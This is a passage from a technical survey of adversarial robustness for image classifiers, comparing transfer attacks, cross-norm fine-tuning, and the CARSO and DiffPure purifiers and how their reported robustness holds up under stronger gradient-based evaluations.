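An attacker with the weights of the ResNet-50 fooled it on 32.2% of images, while an attacker with only one of the other three classifiers fooled it on about 7%. The average across all pairs of different classifiers was 5.8%, so publishing a classifier's weights makes it considerably easier to attack.

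Wang and colleagues, by contrast, stress that robust classifiers share more weaknesses with each other than with ordinary networks of the same design. Attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the robust one only 0.4% of the time. To examine why, they marked each colour value of an image as positive, negative or insensitive, according to the sign and size of its gradient. Maps from different ordinary networks were almost unrelated, while those from robust networks partly agreed, with sensitive pixels concentrated on the main object. Robust training seems to make different networks rely on similar parts of an image.

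The paper's warning that breaking one defence exposes the whole family applies much more to purifiers than to classifiers. Attacks made through one simple diffusion-based purifier, which adds noise to the image and then removes it, succeeded on average 80.4% of the time against a set of other purifiers and the undefended classifier. Every purifier in that experiment was placed in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50, whose weights the attacker had. A private purifier in front of a public classifier may therefore add little secrecy.

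A defender who fine-tunes a public checkpoint and keeps the result private falls between these cases. The attacker lacks the final weights but has the network they came from. Wang and colleagues did not test transfer between a checkpoint and its fine-tuned version. Attacks probably transfer more often there than between separately trained classifiers, because a few epochs of fine-tuning leave much of the network unchanged. Until someone measures this, it is safer to evaluate the fine-tuned network as if its weights were public too.

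### A worked example: an ℓ∞ checkpoint and an ℓ2 attacker

Suppose a defender needs robustness on CIFAR-10 to ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 and has the ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 from the earlier table. Croce and Hein's results let the defender compare three options directly, because the team that trained this network had also trained one of the same design for ℓ2.

| Option | Labels for training | Training | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
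|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the checkpoint as it is | None | None | 90.7 | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| Fine-tune it on ℓ2 attacks | CIFAR-10 labels and pseudo-labels | Three epochs | 92.8 | 80.0 | 47.4 |
| Train a new network on ℓ2 attacks | A full labelled training set | A full run | 94.1 | 81.7 | 43.1 |

The first option needs labels only for testing and keeps the full ℓ∞ protection. It may be enough if the defender can tolerate errors on a third of attacked images.

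Fine-tuning closes almost nine-tenths of the gap in ℓ2 accuracy between the first and third options and raises clean accuracy by 2.1 points. The main loss is in ℓ∞ accuracy, which falls by 18.2 points. Fine-tuning uses the labelled CIFAR-10 photographs and extra pseudo-labelled images. Croce and Hein report that adversarial training at this size with the extra images takes more than 10,000 seconds per epoch, so three epochs take over eight hours and a hundred would take more than eleven days.

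Training from scratch gains another 1.7 points under ℓ2 and 1.3 on clean images, which will seldom justify the extra computation. On ImageNet, it had no advantage. One epoch of further training, which took about six hours, raised an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.7% to 41.5% under ℓ2 changes of size 2 and left its clean accuracy at 62.9%. A ResNet-50 trained for ℓ2 from the start reached 40.5% and 58.7%, respectively. It was trained with a larger budget of 3, which probably explains part of the difference.

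If attackers might also use ℓ∞ changes, E-AT is a better choice than fine-tuning on ℓ2 alone. On the CIFAR-10 network, E-AT gave 78.2% accuracy under ℓ2, 1.8 points less than ℓ2 fine-tuning, and 54.3% under ℓ∞, 6.9 points more. It also raised accuracy under ℓ1 to 58.3%, compared with 34.0% after ℓ2 fine-tuning.

Before doing any of this, the defender should check whether a suitable ℓ2 checkpoint is already public, as one is for CIFAR-10. The defender can also leave the classifier's weights unchanged and train a purifier around it, as in CARSO, but the new defence then includes a classifier trained for the original norm and budget.

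## CARSO, a purifier trained around a frozen robust classifier

Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi (2023) introduced CARSO (Counter-Adversarial Recall of Synthetic Observations) in *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training and Purification Improves Adversarial Robustness*. The final version appeared in a journal as *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

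### From activations to reconstructions

Most purifiers take an image and return a cleaner one. CARSO's purifier works from the classifier's activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an answer. In use, CARSO classifies an image in four steps:

1. The frozen classifier processes the image, and the program records the outputs of 26 of its layers.
2. Small networks compress these outputs into a list of 512 numbers.
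3. A decoder turns this list and 128 random numbers into an image. The program repeats this step with new random numbers until it has eight reconstructions.
4. The same classifier scores all eight reconstructions, and a voting rule combines the scores into one answer.

An adversarial perturbation is tiny in the image but grows from layer to layer in the classifier until it changes the prediction. Ballarin and colleagues speculate that the classifier's activations, which record this growth, characterise an attack better than the image alone. The classifier computes them only from the image, so they cannot add information, but they may make the image's information easier to use.

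The decoder is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images matching given information (here, the activations). During training, an encoder compresses the image and its activations into a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 128 random numbers. The decoder receives numbers drawn from these distributions and learns to reproduce the clean original. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal distribution. After training, the defender can discard the encoder and draw the random numbers from the standard normal distribution.

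Ballarin and colleagues chose this type of network over more capable diffusion models because an attacker can compute exact gradients through it, which makes the test fairer. However, its reconstructions lose detail, which lowers clean accuracy. Training the purifiers took only 2.3 to 3.6 hours on four or eight GPUs.

### The inherited threat model

In each training batch, Ballarin and colleagues perturb a fixed share of the images and leave the rest clean. They split the perturbed images evenly among four attacks: FGSM and PGD, each at budgets ε/2 and ε, where ε is the budget used in the classifier's own adversarial training. The classifiers in the main experiments were trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, so the purifier's budgets are 4/255 and 8/255.

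The program computes these attacks against the classifier alone, so the purifier and the vote don't affect them. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacks change as the network improves, but CARSO's purifier trains against the weaknesses of a fixed network throughout.

The designer still chooses what share of the images to attack. The share was 50% for CIFAR-10, 15% for CIFAR-100 and 1% for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. In TinyImageNet's batches of 1,024 images, that is about ten attacked images, or two or three per attack, so the TinyImageNet purifier spent nearly all its training reconstructing clean images from clean activations.

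The designer could also add other attacks to the training, such as ℓ2 perturbations or small spatial shifts, because any attack on the frozen classifier produces activations and the clean original can always be the target. Ballarin and colleagues kept to the classifier's norm and budget and did not test a broader mix. However, the designer cannot change how the classifier reacts. If an unfamiliar attack makes two different pictures produce similar activations, the purifier has little information to tell them apart. The same classifier must then also label the reconstructions correctly.

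Ballarin and colleagues gave these two jobs to separate networks to find out which job needs a robust classifier. "Attacked" means accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, at 8/255.

| Source of activations | Labels the reconstructions | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 86.86 | 76.13 | 68.06 | 66.65 |
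| Ordinary | Robust | 88.92 | 79.75 | 68.76 | 67.16 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 73.14 | 70.70 | 43.95 | 40.32 |

The robust network is much better than an ordinary network at labelling reconstructions, even on clean images. It was slightly worse as a source of activations on both datasets. On TinyImageNet it was slightly better under attack, by 53.56% to 52.81%, so Ballarin and colleagues kept the all-robust design. On CIFAR, then, CARSO benefits from the inherited adversarial training only in the final step, when it labels the reconstructions.

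### Failures against foreseen attacks

Ballarin and colleagues settled on the four-attack mix after preliminary tests on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They began with PGD alone, the usual choice for adversarial training. They attacked the classifier, passed its activations through the purifier once and classified the reconstruction.

The purifier did poorly on clean images and remained vulnerable to FGSM at the same budget, and to both FGSM and PGD at smaller budgets. Ballarin and colleagues give no figures for these tests. All these images lay inside the source threat model, so strictly speaking the attacks were foreseen. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained digit classifier had stayed robust at every smaller budget.

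The difference probably lies in the training objective. Adversarial training searches the allowed set for the input that is worst for the network in training. The purifier g minimises an average instead:

min over g of E over x and a of [ error( g(h(a(x))), x ) ]

Here, a is an attack picked from the mix (or no attack), h gives the classifier's activations, and the error compares the reconstruction with the clean image x. The formula leaves out the random numbers and the penalty. It includes no search for the perturbation that is hardest to remove. PGD finds images on which the classifier's loss is high, which may not be the ones the purifier reconstructs worst.

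A low training error therefore gives little assurance about other images in the allowed set, even though attacks that produce them count as foreseen.

Ballarin and colleagues fixed the failures by adding the missing cases to training, and every smaller mix they tried did worse. Robust accuracy was still lower when each batch contained only one type and strength of attack, so they mixed all four attacks within every batch. An adaptive attacker would target the purifier itself, which none of the four attacks does.

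### Which steps need labels

CARSO's purifier trains on unlabelled perturbations, and its voting rule needs no labels.

The training attacks can involve labels, because Ballarin and colleagues used FGSM and PGD to raise the cross-entropy loss on a particular label. A defender without labels could use the classifier's prediction instead. They could then train a CARSO purifier with a downloaded classifier and unlabelled images, and would need labels only to test it.

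### Accuracy with and without the purifier

The next table compares each classifier on its own to the same classifier with CARSO built around it. Ballarin and colleagues tested the classifiers with standard AutoAttack and CARSO with the version for randomised defences. The results for the older classifiers come from an appendix on weaker starting points.

| Dataset and year of classifier | Classifier clean | Classifier attacked | CARSO clean | CARSO attacked |
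|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2023 | 92.16 | 67.73 | 86.86 | 76.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2020 | 89.48 | 62.80 | 83.61 | 73.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 2021 | 87.33 | 60.75 | 81.52 | 70.70 |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 | 73.85 | 39.18 | 68.06 | 66.65 |
| CIFAR-100, 2021 | 62.41 | 32.06 | 57.23 | 55.80 |
| TinyImageNet, 2023 | 65.19 | 31.30 | 56.32 | 53.56 |

Taken at face value, these are large gains for a few hours of training. On CIFAR-10, CARSO scores 2.4 points above the 2024 record network. On CIFAR-100, it scores 24 points above the best adversarially trained classifier in the paper's comparison. Clean accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points on the CIFAR datasets and by almost 9 on TinyImageNet.

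The weaker classifiers gained about as much as the stronger ones, so the method does not depend on one exceptional checkpoint. But CARSO's three CIFAR-10 scores follow the same order as those of the classifiers alone, so improving CARSO still requires a better classifier.

CARSO's CIFAR-100 results are surprisingly high. Telling a hundred classes apart under attack is normally harder than telling ten apart, and the share of correct answers that the classifiers alone kept under attack fell from 73% on CIFAR-10 to 53% on CIFAR-100. With CARSO, the share rose from 88% to 98%. On CIFAR-100, CARSO lost only 1.4 points of accuracy under attack, while the 2023 classifier alone lost 35 at the same perturbation budget. CARSO either removed nearly every perturbation or stopped the attack from finding the damaging ones.

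The version with two ordinary networks raises the same doubt, because it lost only 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 under attack even though ordinary classifiers have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255.

### How the vote works

The voting rule is central to the dispute. Let l(i, α) be the classifier's logit for class i on reconstruction α. CARSO gives class i the probability

P(i) = (1/Z) × product over the eight reconstructions of exp( exp( l(i, α) ) )

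where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying exponentials amounts to adding their exponents, so the winner is the class with the largest sum

S(i) = exp( l(i, 1) ) + exp( l(i, 2) ) + … + exp( l(i, 8) )

Ballarin and colleagues designed the rule to prevent an attacker from swinging the vote by controlling only a few reconstructions, and it does prevent one way of doing so. Suppose all eight reconstructions give the correct class a logit of 5 and a wrong class a logit of 2, and an attacker then pushes the correct logit on one of them down to −30. Averaging the logits gives the correct class 0.6 and the wrong class 2, so the attack succeeds. Under CARSO's rule, the damaged reconstruction adds almost nothing to the correct class's score, and the correct class still wins by about 1,039 to 59.

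The rule is weaker against an attacker who raises a wrong logit. If one reconstruction gives the wrong class a logit of 9 instead of 2, averaging still favours the correct class, by 5 to 2.9, but CARSO's rule picks the wrong class, by about 8,155 to 1,187. In general, a single reconstruction decides the vote if its logit for a wrong class exceeds the highest correct-class logit among all eight by more than ln 8, or about 2.1. Z is the same for every class, so it cannot change which one wins, though Ballarin and colleagues argue that the larger Z counteracts such increases.

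They also repeated the tests with other voting rules, keeping everything else the same.

| Voting rule | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARSO's rule | 86.86 | 76.13 | 68.06 | 66.65 |
| Average of logits | 86.88 | 0.86 | 68.08 | 4.36 |
| Average of probabilities | 86.88 | 0.92 | 68.07 | 4.39 |
| Majority vote | 86.91 | 86.02 | 68.05 | 66.98 |

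The choice of rule makes almost no difference on clean images. Under attack, averaging reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 to less than 1%, compared with 67.7% for the classifier alone, so the purifier has made a robust classifier easier to attack. The attacker's budget does not limit the resulting changes to the reconstructions, and these are evidently large enough to defeat the classifier.

### Real robustness or hidden gradients

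Ballarin and colleagues take the collapse under averaging as proof that their rule is central to the defence's robustness, but the same numbers would appear if the rule merely hid the gradients that AutoAttack follows. They reject the majority-vote results for that reason, because over 99% of the gradients were zero or invalid. On CIFAR-100, however, the attack did hardly better with usable gradients than with almost none, since the score they accept is 66.65% and the majority-vote score is 66.98%. On CIFAR-10 the gap is about ten points, so the attack did make some progress there.

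The exponentials could hide gradients in two ways, the first of which is saturation. If the logits are 5 and 2 on all eight reconstructions, the two sums differ by 1,128, and the wrong class gets a probability of about exp(−1,128). This rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes too. AutoAttack checks for vanishing gradients and raised no warnings, so CARSO probably avoids this extreme.

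The second is harder to detect. Each reconstruction's influence on the sum grows exponentially with its logit, so one with a logit of 5 has 20 times the influence of one with a logit of 2. The gradient then depends mostly on the one or two reconstructions with the highest logits. These may change with the next random draw, so a step that works against one draw may fail against another. AutoAttack averages gradients over 20 draws, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

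If CARSO's robustness is real, it must depend heavily on its vote. A version that averages logits instead, with the same purifier and classifier, labels only about 1% of images correctly when attacked. If CARSO's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 76%, it must label at least 76% of those same adversarial images correctly, since they were made within the same budget. The two rules would then disagree on about three-quarters of the images, although their clean accuracies differ by 0.02 points. This is possible, since an attack may make the reconstructions disagree with each other much more than they do on clean images. Submitting the images to CARSO would test this without a new attack, but Ballarin and colleagues do not report doing so.

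*Strength in Numbers* (2018) reports a similar check for a defence that averages the probabilities of several networks. Turning logits into probabilities might hide gradients, so the paper removes that step and attacks each network's logits directly. It also keeps doubling the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling.

### What the published checks establish

Every part of CARSO has an exact gradient, so gradient masking can't come from a non-differentiable step. It could still occur if the gradients are too small or too erratic to guide an attack.

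Ballarin and colleagues also tested CARSO on CIFAR-10 with an attack developed for testing diffusion-based purifiers, which uses 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step. The same attack had reduced the accuracy of one such purifier, by Lin and colleagues, from 78.1% to 66.4%. CARSO kept 76.9%, slightly more than under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack was not the weaker of the two attacks. However, both attacks follow gradients through the same vote, and the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences leaves out the gradient-free Square Attack. All the reported results for CARSO therefore come from gradient-based attacks.

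The last check raises the ℓ∞ budget to 0.95, about 30 times the usual 8/255. CARSO's accuracy fell below 4.7% on CIFAR-10, below 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and to about zero on TinyImageNet. All three are at or below random guessing, as they should be. Carlini points out in a blog post, *yet another broken defense*, that a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture grey, so a correct evaluation on ten classes can never report more than 10% at that budget. Accuracy above random guessing would have proved that the attack was failing. The low scores show only that the attack succeeds when it can replace almost the whole image, and they give little information about accuracy at 8/255.

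Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence whose designers misread this kind of test. The designers took the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as crucial evidence against gradient masking, although accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a numerically unstable calculation in the defence's output. CARSO passes the test that this defence failed, but accuracies at several budgets between 8/255 and 0.5 would have been more informative than a single one at 0.95.

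A defence can also pass such checks and still fail. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) concerns a classifier that, like CARSO, combines many predictions for one image. The classifier had scored well under AutoAttack, and unlimited attacks on it had produced images with features of the target class, which seemed to show that its gradients were meaningful. A stronger adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* disputes the size of this drop. It reports that the attack code let some changes reach 160/255 when the limit was 8/255, and that the defence kept some robustness under properly limited attacks. The case is a reason to test CARSO's vote with an attack designed for it, and to check that the attack stays within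 its budget.

Ballarin and colleagues' code repository (2023) includes trained models, so outsiders could run such an attack, but nobody appears to have published an independent re-evaluation. For now, the accuracies in the tables are upper bounds, and the evidence leans towards gradient masking on CIFAR-100. A defender can't assume that CARSO is at least as robust as the classifier inside it. If the vote only hides gradients, an attacker who gets around it may face a defence about as weak as the version that scored 0.9%.

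### The claim about unforeseen threats

The abstract of the first version, in 2023, stated that CARSO also protects itself against unforeseen threats. The abstract of the 2024 revision omits that statement and claims improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Ballarin (2025) later included the work in a doctoral thesis, *Representation learning for robust and adaptable artificial intelligence*. Its abstract makes the earlier claim in a more general form, listing models that withstand "unforeseen adversarial perturbation" among the thesis's applications.

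The experiments in the journal paper and the thesis do not test this. Apart from the check at 0.95, every attack stays within 8/255 in ℓ∞, the same limit used to train both the classifier and the purifier. The purifier had not been trained against AutoAttack's search algorithms or attacks on the whole defence, but all the images these attacks could produce were inside the source threat model.

A test of the original claim would use ℓ1, ℓ2 or spatial attacks. The ℓ∞-trained classifiers that Croce and Hein tested kept only 5% to 11% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. CARSO uses this kind of classifier both to supply the activations and to label the reconstructions. Its purifier was not trained on ℓ1 perturbations either. The purifier might still remove some of them, because it rebuilds each image from a short list of numbers, but Ballarin and colleagues report robust accuracy only under ℓ∞ attacks.

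## DiffPure, a purifier trained without any attack

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which places a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images, in front of an ordinary classifier. Training DiffPure involves no attacks and no classifier, whereas CARSO's purifier trains on attacks against one particular classifier.

### Adding noise and removing it

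A diffusion model trains on clean images without labels. The training program adds random noise of varying strength to each image, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To generate a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure starts partway through this process, from a noisy version of the attacked image x_a. The forward step is a single calculation:

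x(t\*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · z

Here z is random Gaussian noise, and t\* is the noise level, from 0 for none to 1 for almost pure noise. As t\* rises, α falls from 1 towards 0. The reverse process then returns to 0 in small steps of length h:

new x = x + ½β(t)h · [ x + 2s(x, t) ] + √(β(t)h) · z′

β(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise at level t, and s is the network's estimate of the direction in which noisy images become more probable. Each step removes some of the old noise and adds a little fresh noise z′. The classifier labels the final image.

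On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used a t\* of about 0.1 and an h of 0.001, which gives 100 reverse steps. α is then about 0.9, so the forward step multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 is 0.06 on this scale, so the noise is typically about five times as large.

Two theorems describe the choice of t\*. The first shows that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as a group when the noise increases. The second limits the damage to the picture. With high probability,

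‖purified − clean‖₂ ≤ ‖perturbation‖₂ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where γ grows with t\* and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content that the classifier needs. The bound is never smaller than the perturbation itself, so it does not prove that purification brings an image closer to the clean original.

### The attack-free argument and the noise level

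Nie and colleagues argue that, unlike adversarial training, a purifier trained only on clean images is not tied to particular attacks, because the noise it adds covers any small change, whatever its pattern. Its source threat model S(x) contains only x, so every real attack is unforeseen. The defender can also put the same purifier in front of a different classifier without retraining either.

The argument assumes that the perturbation is small compared with the noise, and the defender has to decide how small when setting t\*. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t\* to 0.1 for ℓ∞ attacks, 0.075 for ℓ2 attacks, 0.15 for StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly, and 0.125 for a test that combined all three. A defender who picks the best of these values is using knowledge of the attack, even though the diffusion model never trained on it. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*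 (Lee and Kim, 2023) points out that a defender without attacked images has no proper way to validate such settings.

### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 images per dataset, mainly with AutoAttack, averaging gradients over 20 random draws. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, while the best adversarially trained network of the same design in their comparison kept 65.2%. Under ℓ2 changes of 0.5, DiffPure kept 78.6% and adversarial training 78.3%. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, DiffPure kept 40.9% and adversarial training 37.9%.

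The next table adds DiffPure to Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, which used a larger ℓ2 budget of 1.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Trained on ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Trained on StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| Perceptual training, own features | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

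On these figures, DiffPure beat every network, even on the attack that network was trained against. But the results depended on how well AutoAttack could follow gradients through the purifier.

### Better gradients

Computing an exact gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of all 100 reverse steps, which takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation along the same path and needs little memory. The method is exact for a continuous process, but DiffPure takes steps of finite length, and the resulting numerical errors can send the attack in a poor direction.

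Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, so ordinary gradient computation fits in memory. They attacked the WideResNet-28-10 version with 200 steps of PGD and 20 random draws per step. DiffPure's accuracy under ℓ∞ attack was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients.

The choice of attack mattered too. AutoAttack with the better gradients still left accuracy at 63.6%. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, suggest that a purifier's randomness can cause AutoAttack to choose poor step sizes. An attack that treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged left accuracy at 81.5%, although earlier work had considered this attack the strongest test for purifiers.

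Lee and Kim also put the purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Nie and colleagues had reported that this combination improved robustness, but under the new attack, adding the purifier reduced accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%. Adding a purifier also made a robust classifier easier to attack in the version of CARSO that averages logits.

Li and colleagues, who also propose a purifier, computed the exact gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. With 200 PGD steps and 20 draws, their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy with a WideResNet-70-16 to 45.8%, compared with 51.1% in Lee and Kim's test and 71.3% originally. Doubling the number of draws or steps changed the result by less than half a point. An earlier test with exact gradients gave 53.5%, and Li and colleagues attribute the higher figure to too few attack steps or draws. Their attack runs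 the diffusion network 400,000 times per image, which helps explain why weaker tests were common.

Under this attack, more noise also improved robustness. With a faster reverse process, raising t\* from 0.1 to 0.15 increased accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%. Less noise had worked better in Nie and colleagues' weaker test, so the best setting depends on the strength of the attack used to choose it.

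### The effect of randomness

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) asked how much of DiffPure's robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the random noise. They fixed the noise and used the same values in the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy under PGD from 71.9% to 23.7%. Averaging gradients over random draws, without knowing the test noise, had lowered it only to 59.3%. On ImageNet, fixing the noise lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5% under an attack with approximate gradients.

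The noise has such a large effect because it largely determines where the purified image ends up. When Liu and Wei purified one image repeatedly with different noise, the directions in which it moved had an average correlation of 0.22. With fixed noise and slightly different input images, the correlation was 0.93. A perturbation optimised for one draw of noise is therefore poorly suited to another. Even after averaging, the attack's perturbations had a correlation of 0.17 with those computed for the noise used in the test.

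Liu and Wei call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. The right figure depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep freshly generated random numbers secret, and an attacker who doesn't know them cannot carry out the fixed-noise attack. The 23.7% figure applies if the defence reuses its noise or generates it predictably. Being able to submit the same image many times may also help an attacker, since a single failure of the defence could be enough.

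In the same experiments, purification moved attacked images further from their originals, from an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 to 3.64, which contradicts the usual picture of purification as a return to the clean image. It is therefore a mistake to attack DiffPure as if it returned its input unchanged. The protection that remains with fixed noise comes from compression. Purification reduced the average distance between a group of nearby images and their centre from 1.00 to 0.24, which leaves an attacker less room to push an image across the classifier's boundary. Raising the noise from 10 to 150 steps strengthened the compression and increased fixed-noise accuracy from 0.1% to 35.3%.

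Random draws also affect the final test, after the attack has finished. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, combined exact gradients with a test that purifies each attacked image 50 times and averages the classifier's outputs. In three attacks on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one purification per image, and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50.

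Using too few purifications per image at this stage can make a defence look weaker than it is, particularly if the tester counts an attack as successful after the first wrong answer. When Du and colleagues retested an earlier attack with 50 purifications per image, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.6%, compared with the published 46.9%. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 41.8% on 510 images.

| Test on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | Classifier | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
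|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10 | Adjoint | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim, PGD | WideResNet-28-10 | Surrogate | 46.8 |
| Li and colleagues, PGD | WideResNet-70-16 | Exact | 45.8 |
| Du and colleagues, PGD, 50 purifications | WideResNet-28-10 | Exact | 41.8 |

The results for ℓ2 changes of 0.5 held up much better. Lee and Kim measured 79.5% accuracy, and Du and colleagues measured 77.7% with averaging and 70.0% without it. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues found 22% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes with a ResNet-50, about half the original figure, though they used only 100 images.

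### Blur, patches and distortion

The argument for training without attacks is weakest for attacks that change pixel values by large amounts. A patch replaces part of the picture, and moving an outline by a pixel or two can greatly change many pixel values. Noise that hides a faint pattern may not hide these changes, and a smoothly distorted object can still resemble the natural images the diffusion model was trained on.

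*NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Its blur attack adjusts the weights of a filter that averages each pixel with its neighbours. The patch attack fills a 7-by-7-pixel square at the centre of the image, and the distortion attack moves pixels by up to three positions before smoothing.

They also developed NAPPure, a purifier that estimates the clean image x and the settings p of the attacker's change together. For an attacked image x_a, it minimises

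E[ ‖D(x + noise) − x‖² ] + λ₁ · φ(p) + λ₂ · ‖x_a − f(x, p)‖²

D is a diffusion model's denoiser, so the first term favours images that look natural. The second term penalises large changes, and the third requires that applying the change f to x reproduces the attacked image. NAPPure takes 500 optimisation steps per image.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Blur | Patch | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
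| None | 96.7 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training on the same kind of change | 74.2–87.3 | 35.4 | 20.1 | 76.4 | 14.3 |
| DiffPure | 89.3 | 79.1 | 59.4 | 69.7 | 23.1 |
| NAPPure, given the kind of change | 84.4–91.9 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| NAPPure, allowing for all four kinds | 87.3 | 76.6 | 60.5 | 76.4 | 25.4 |

DiffPure gives some protection against all four attacks but is much weaker against distortion. On a traffic-sign dataset, where shape matters more, it kept 46.3% accuracy under patches and 21.9% under distortion. These figures are probably too high, since the 79.1% under ℓ∞ is far above the accuracy that remained under the stronger attacks.

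NAPPure roughly doubles accuracy under distortion on both datasets, but the designer must supply f, the kind of change to undo. Nan and colleagues also tuned λ₁ and λ₂ on attacked images. NAPPure therefore depends fully on a threat model, even though its diffusion model trains only on clean images. When NAPPure had to allow for all four kinds of change on CIFAR-10, its average accuracy under attack was only 1.9 points above DiffPure's.

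### The remaining advantage and its cost

Li and colleagues compared DiffPure with classifiers trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. They attacked DiffPure with exact-gradient PGD and the classifiers with AutoAttack. The budgets for ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks were 8/255, 12 and 1 respectively on CIFAR-10, and 4/255, 75 and 2 on ImageNet-100.

| Dataset and defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
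| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ImageNet-100, trained on ℓ∞ | 79.5 | 50.3 | 3.9 | 23.8 |
| ImageNet-100, DiffPure | 77.3 | 22.2 | 55.5 | 58.4 |

DiffPure is about 28 points worse under ℓ∞ on both datasets, but its lead under the other two norms is large enough to remain even with considerable measurement error. Much of that lead comes from comparing it with classifiers trained on a single norm. After Croce and Hein's brief fine-tuning on ℓ∞ and ℓ1, a WideResNet-70-16 had higher accuracy than DiffPure under both norms at the same CIFAR-10 budgets, though the attacks differed. A defender who can name the likely norms is therefore better off training for them. DiffPure is more useful against small changes that nobody anticipated. Its 55.0% under StAdv is less reliable evidence of this because that test relied on adjoint gradients.

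DiffPure also does well against attackers who cannot compute gradients through it. Under Square Attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.5%, compared with 76.3% for the best adversarially trained classifier. This advantage may shrink if the attacker has a similar purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks made through one diffusion-based purifier often worked against others, and DiffPure uses publicly available diffusion models.

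The original version is slow. Li and colleagues measured 4.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 100 reverse steps on an NVIDIA 3090 graphics card. DDIM, a different reverse method, adds no fresh noise and can take much larger steps. It took 0.25 seconds with five steps and 0.06 seconds with one, and accuracy under ℓ∞ attack stayed at 42% to 43%. Averaging 50 purifications would multiply the computation by 50, although a graphics card can run many of them in parallel.

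## Purifiers trained on perturbed images, with and without labels

DiffPure's diffusion model is not trained on attacked images, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations was 42% to 46% in the strongest tests. Other designers train the purifier on perturbed images, hoping to remove at least those perturbations more reliably. These purifiers differ in whether they use class labels in the training loss, in the search for perturbations, in both or in neither.

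### Matching pixels, features or logits

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2018) compared several losses in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. Their denoiser g estimates the perturbation in an attacked image x′ and subtracts it. The classifier behind it stays fixed. They trained versions of g to reduce one of four quantities:

- **Pixels:** the difference between g(x′) and the clean image x.
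- **Features:** the difference between the classifier's late-layer activations for g(x′) and for x.
- **Logits:** the difference between the classifier's class scores for g(x′) and for x.
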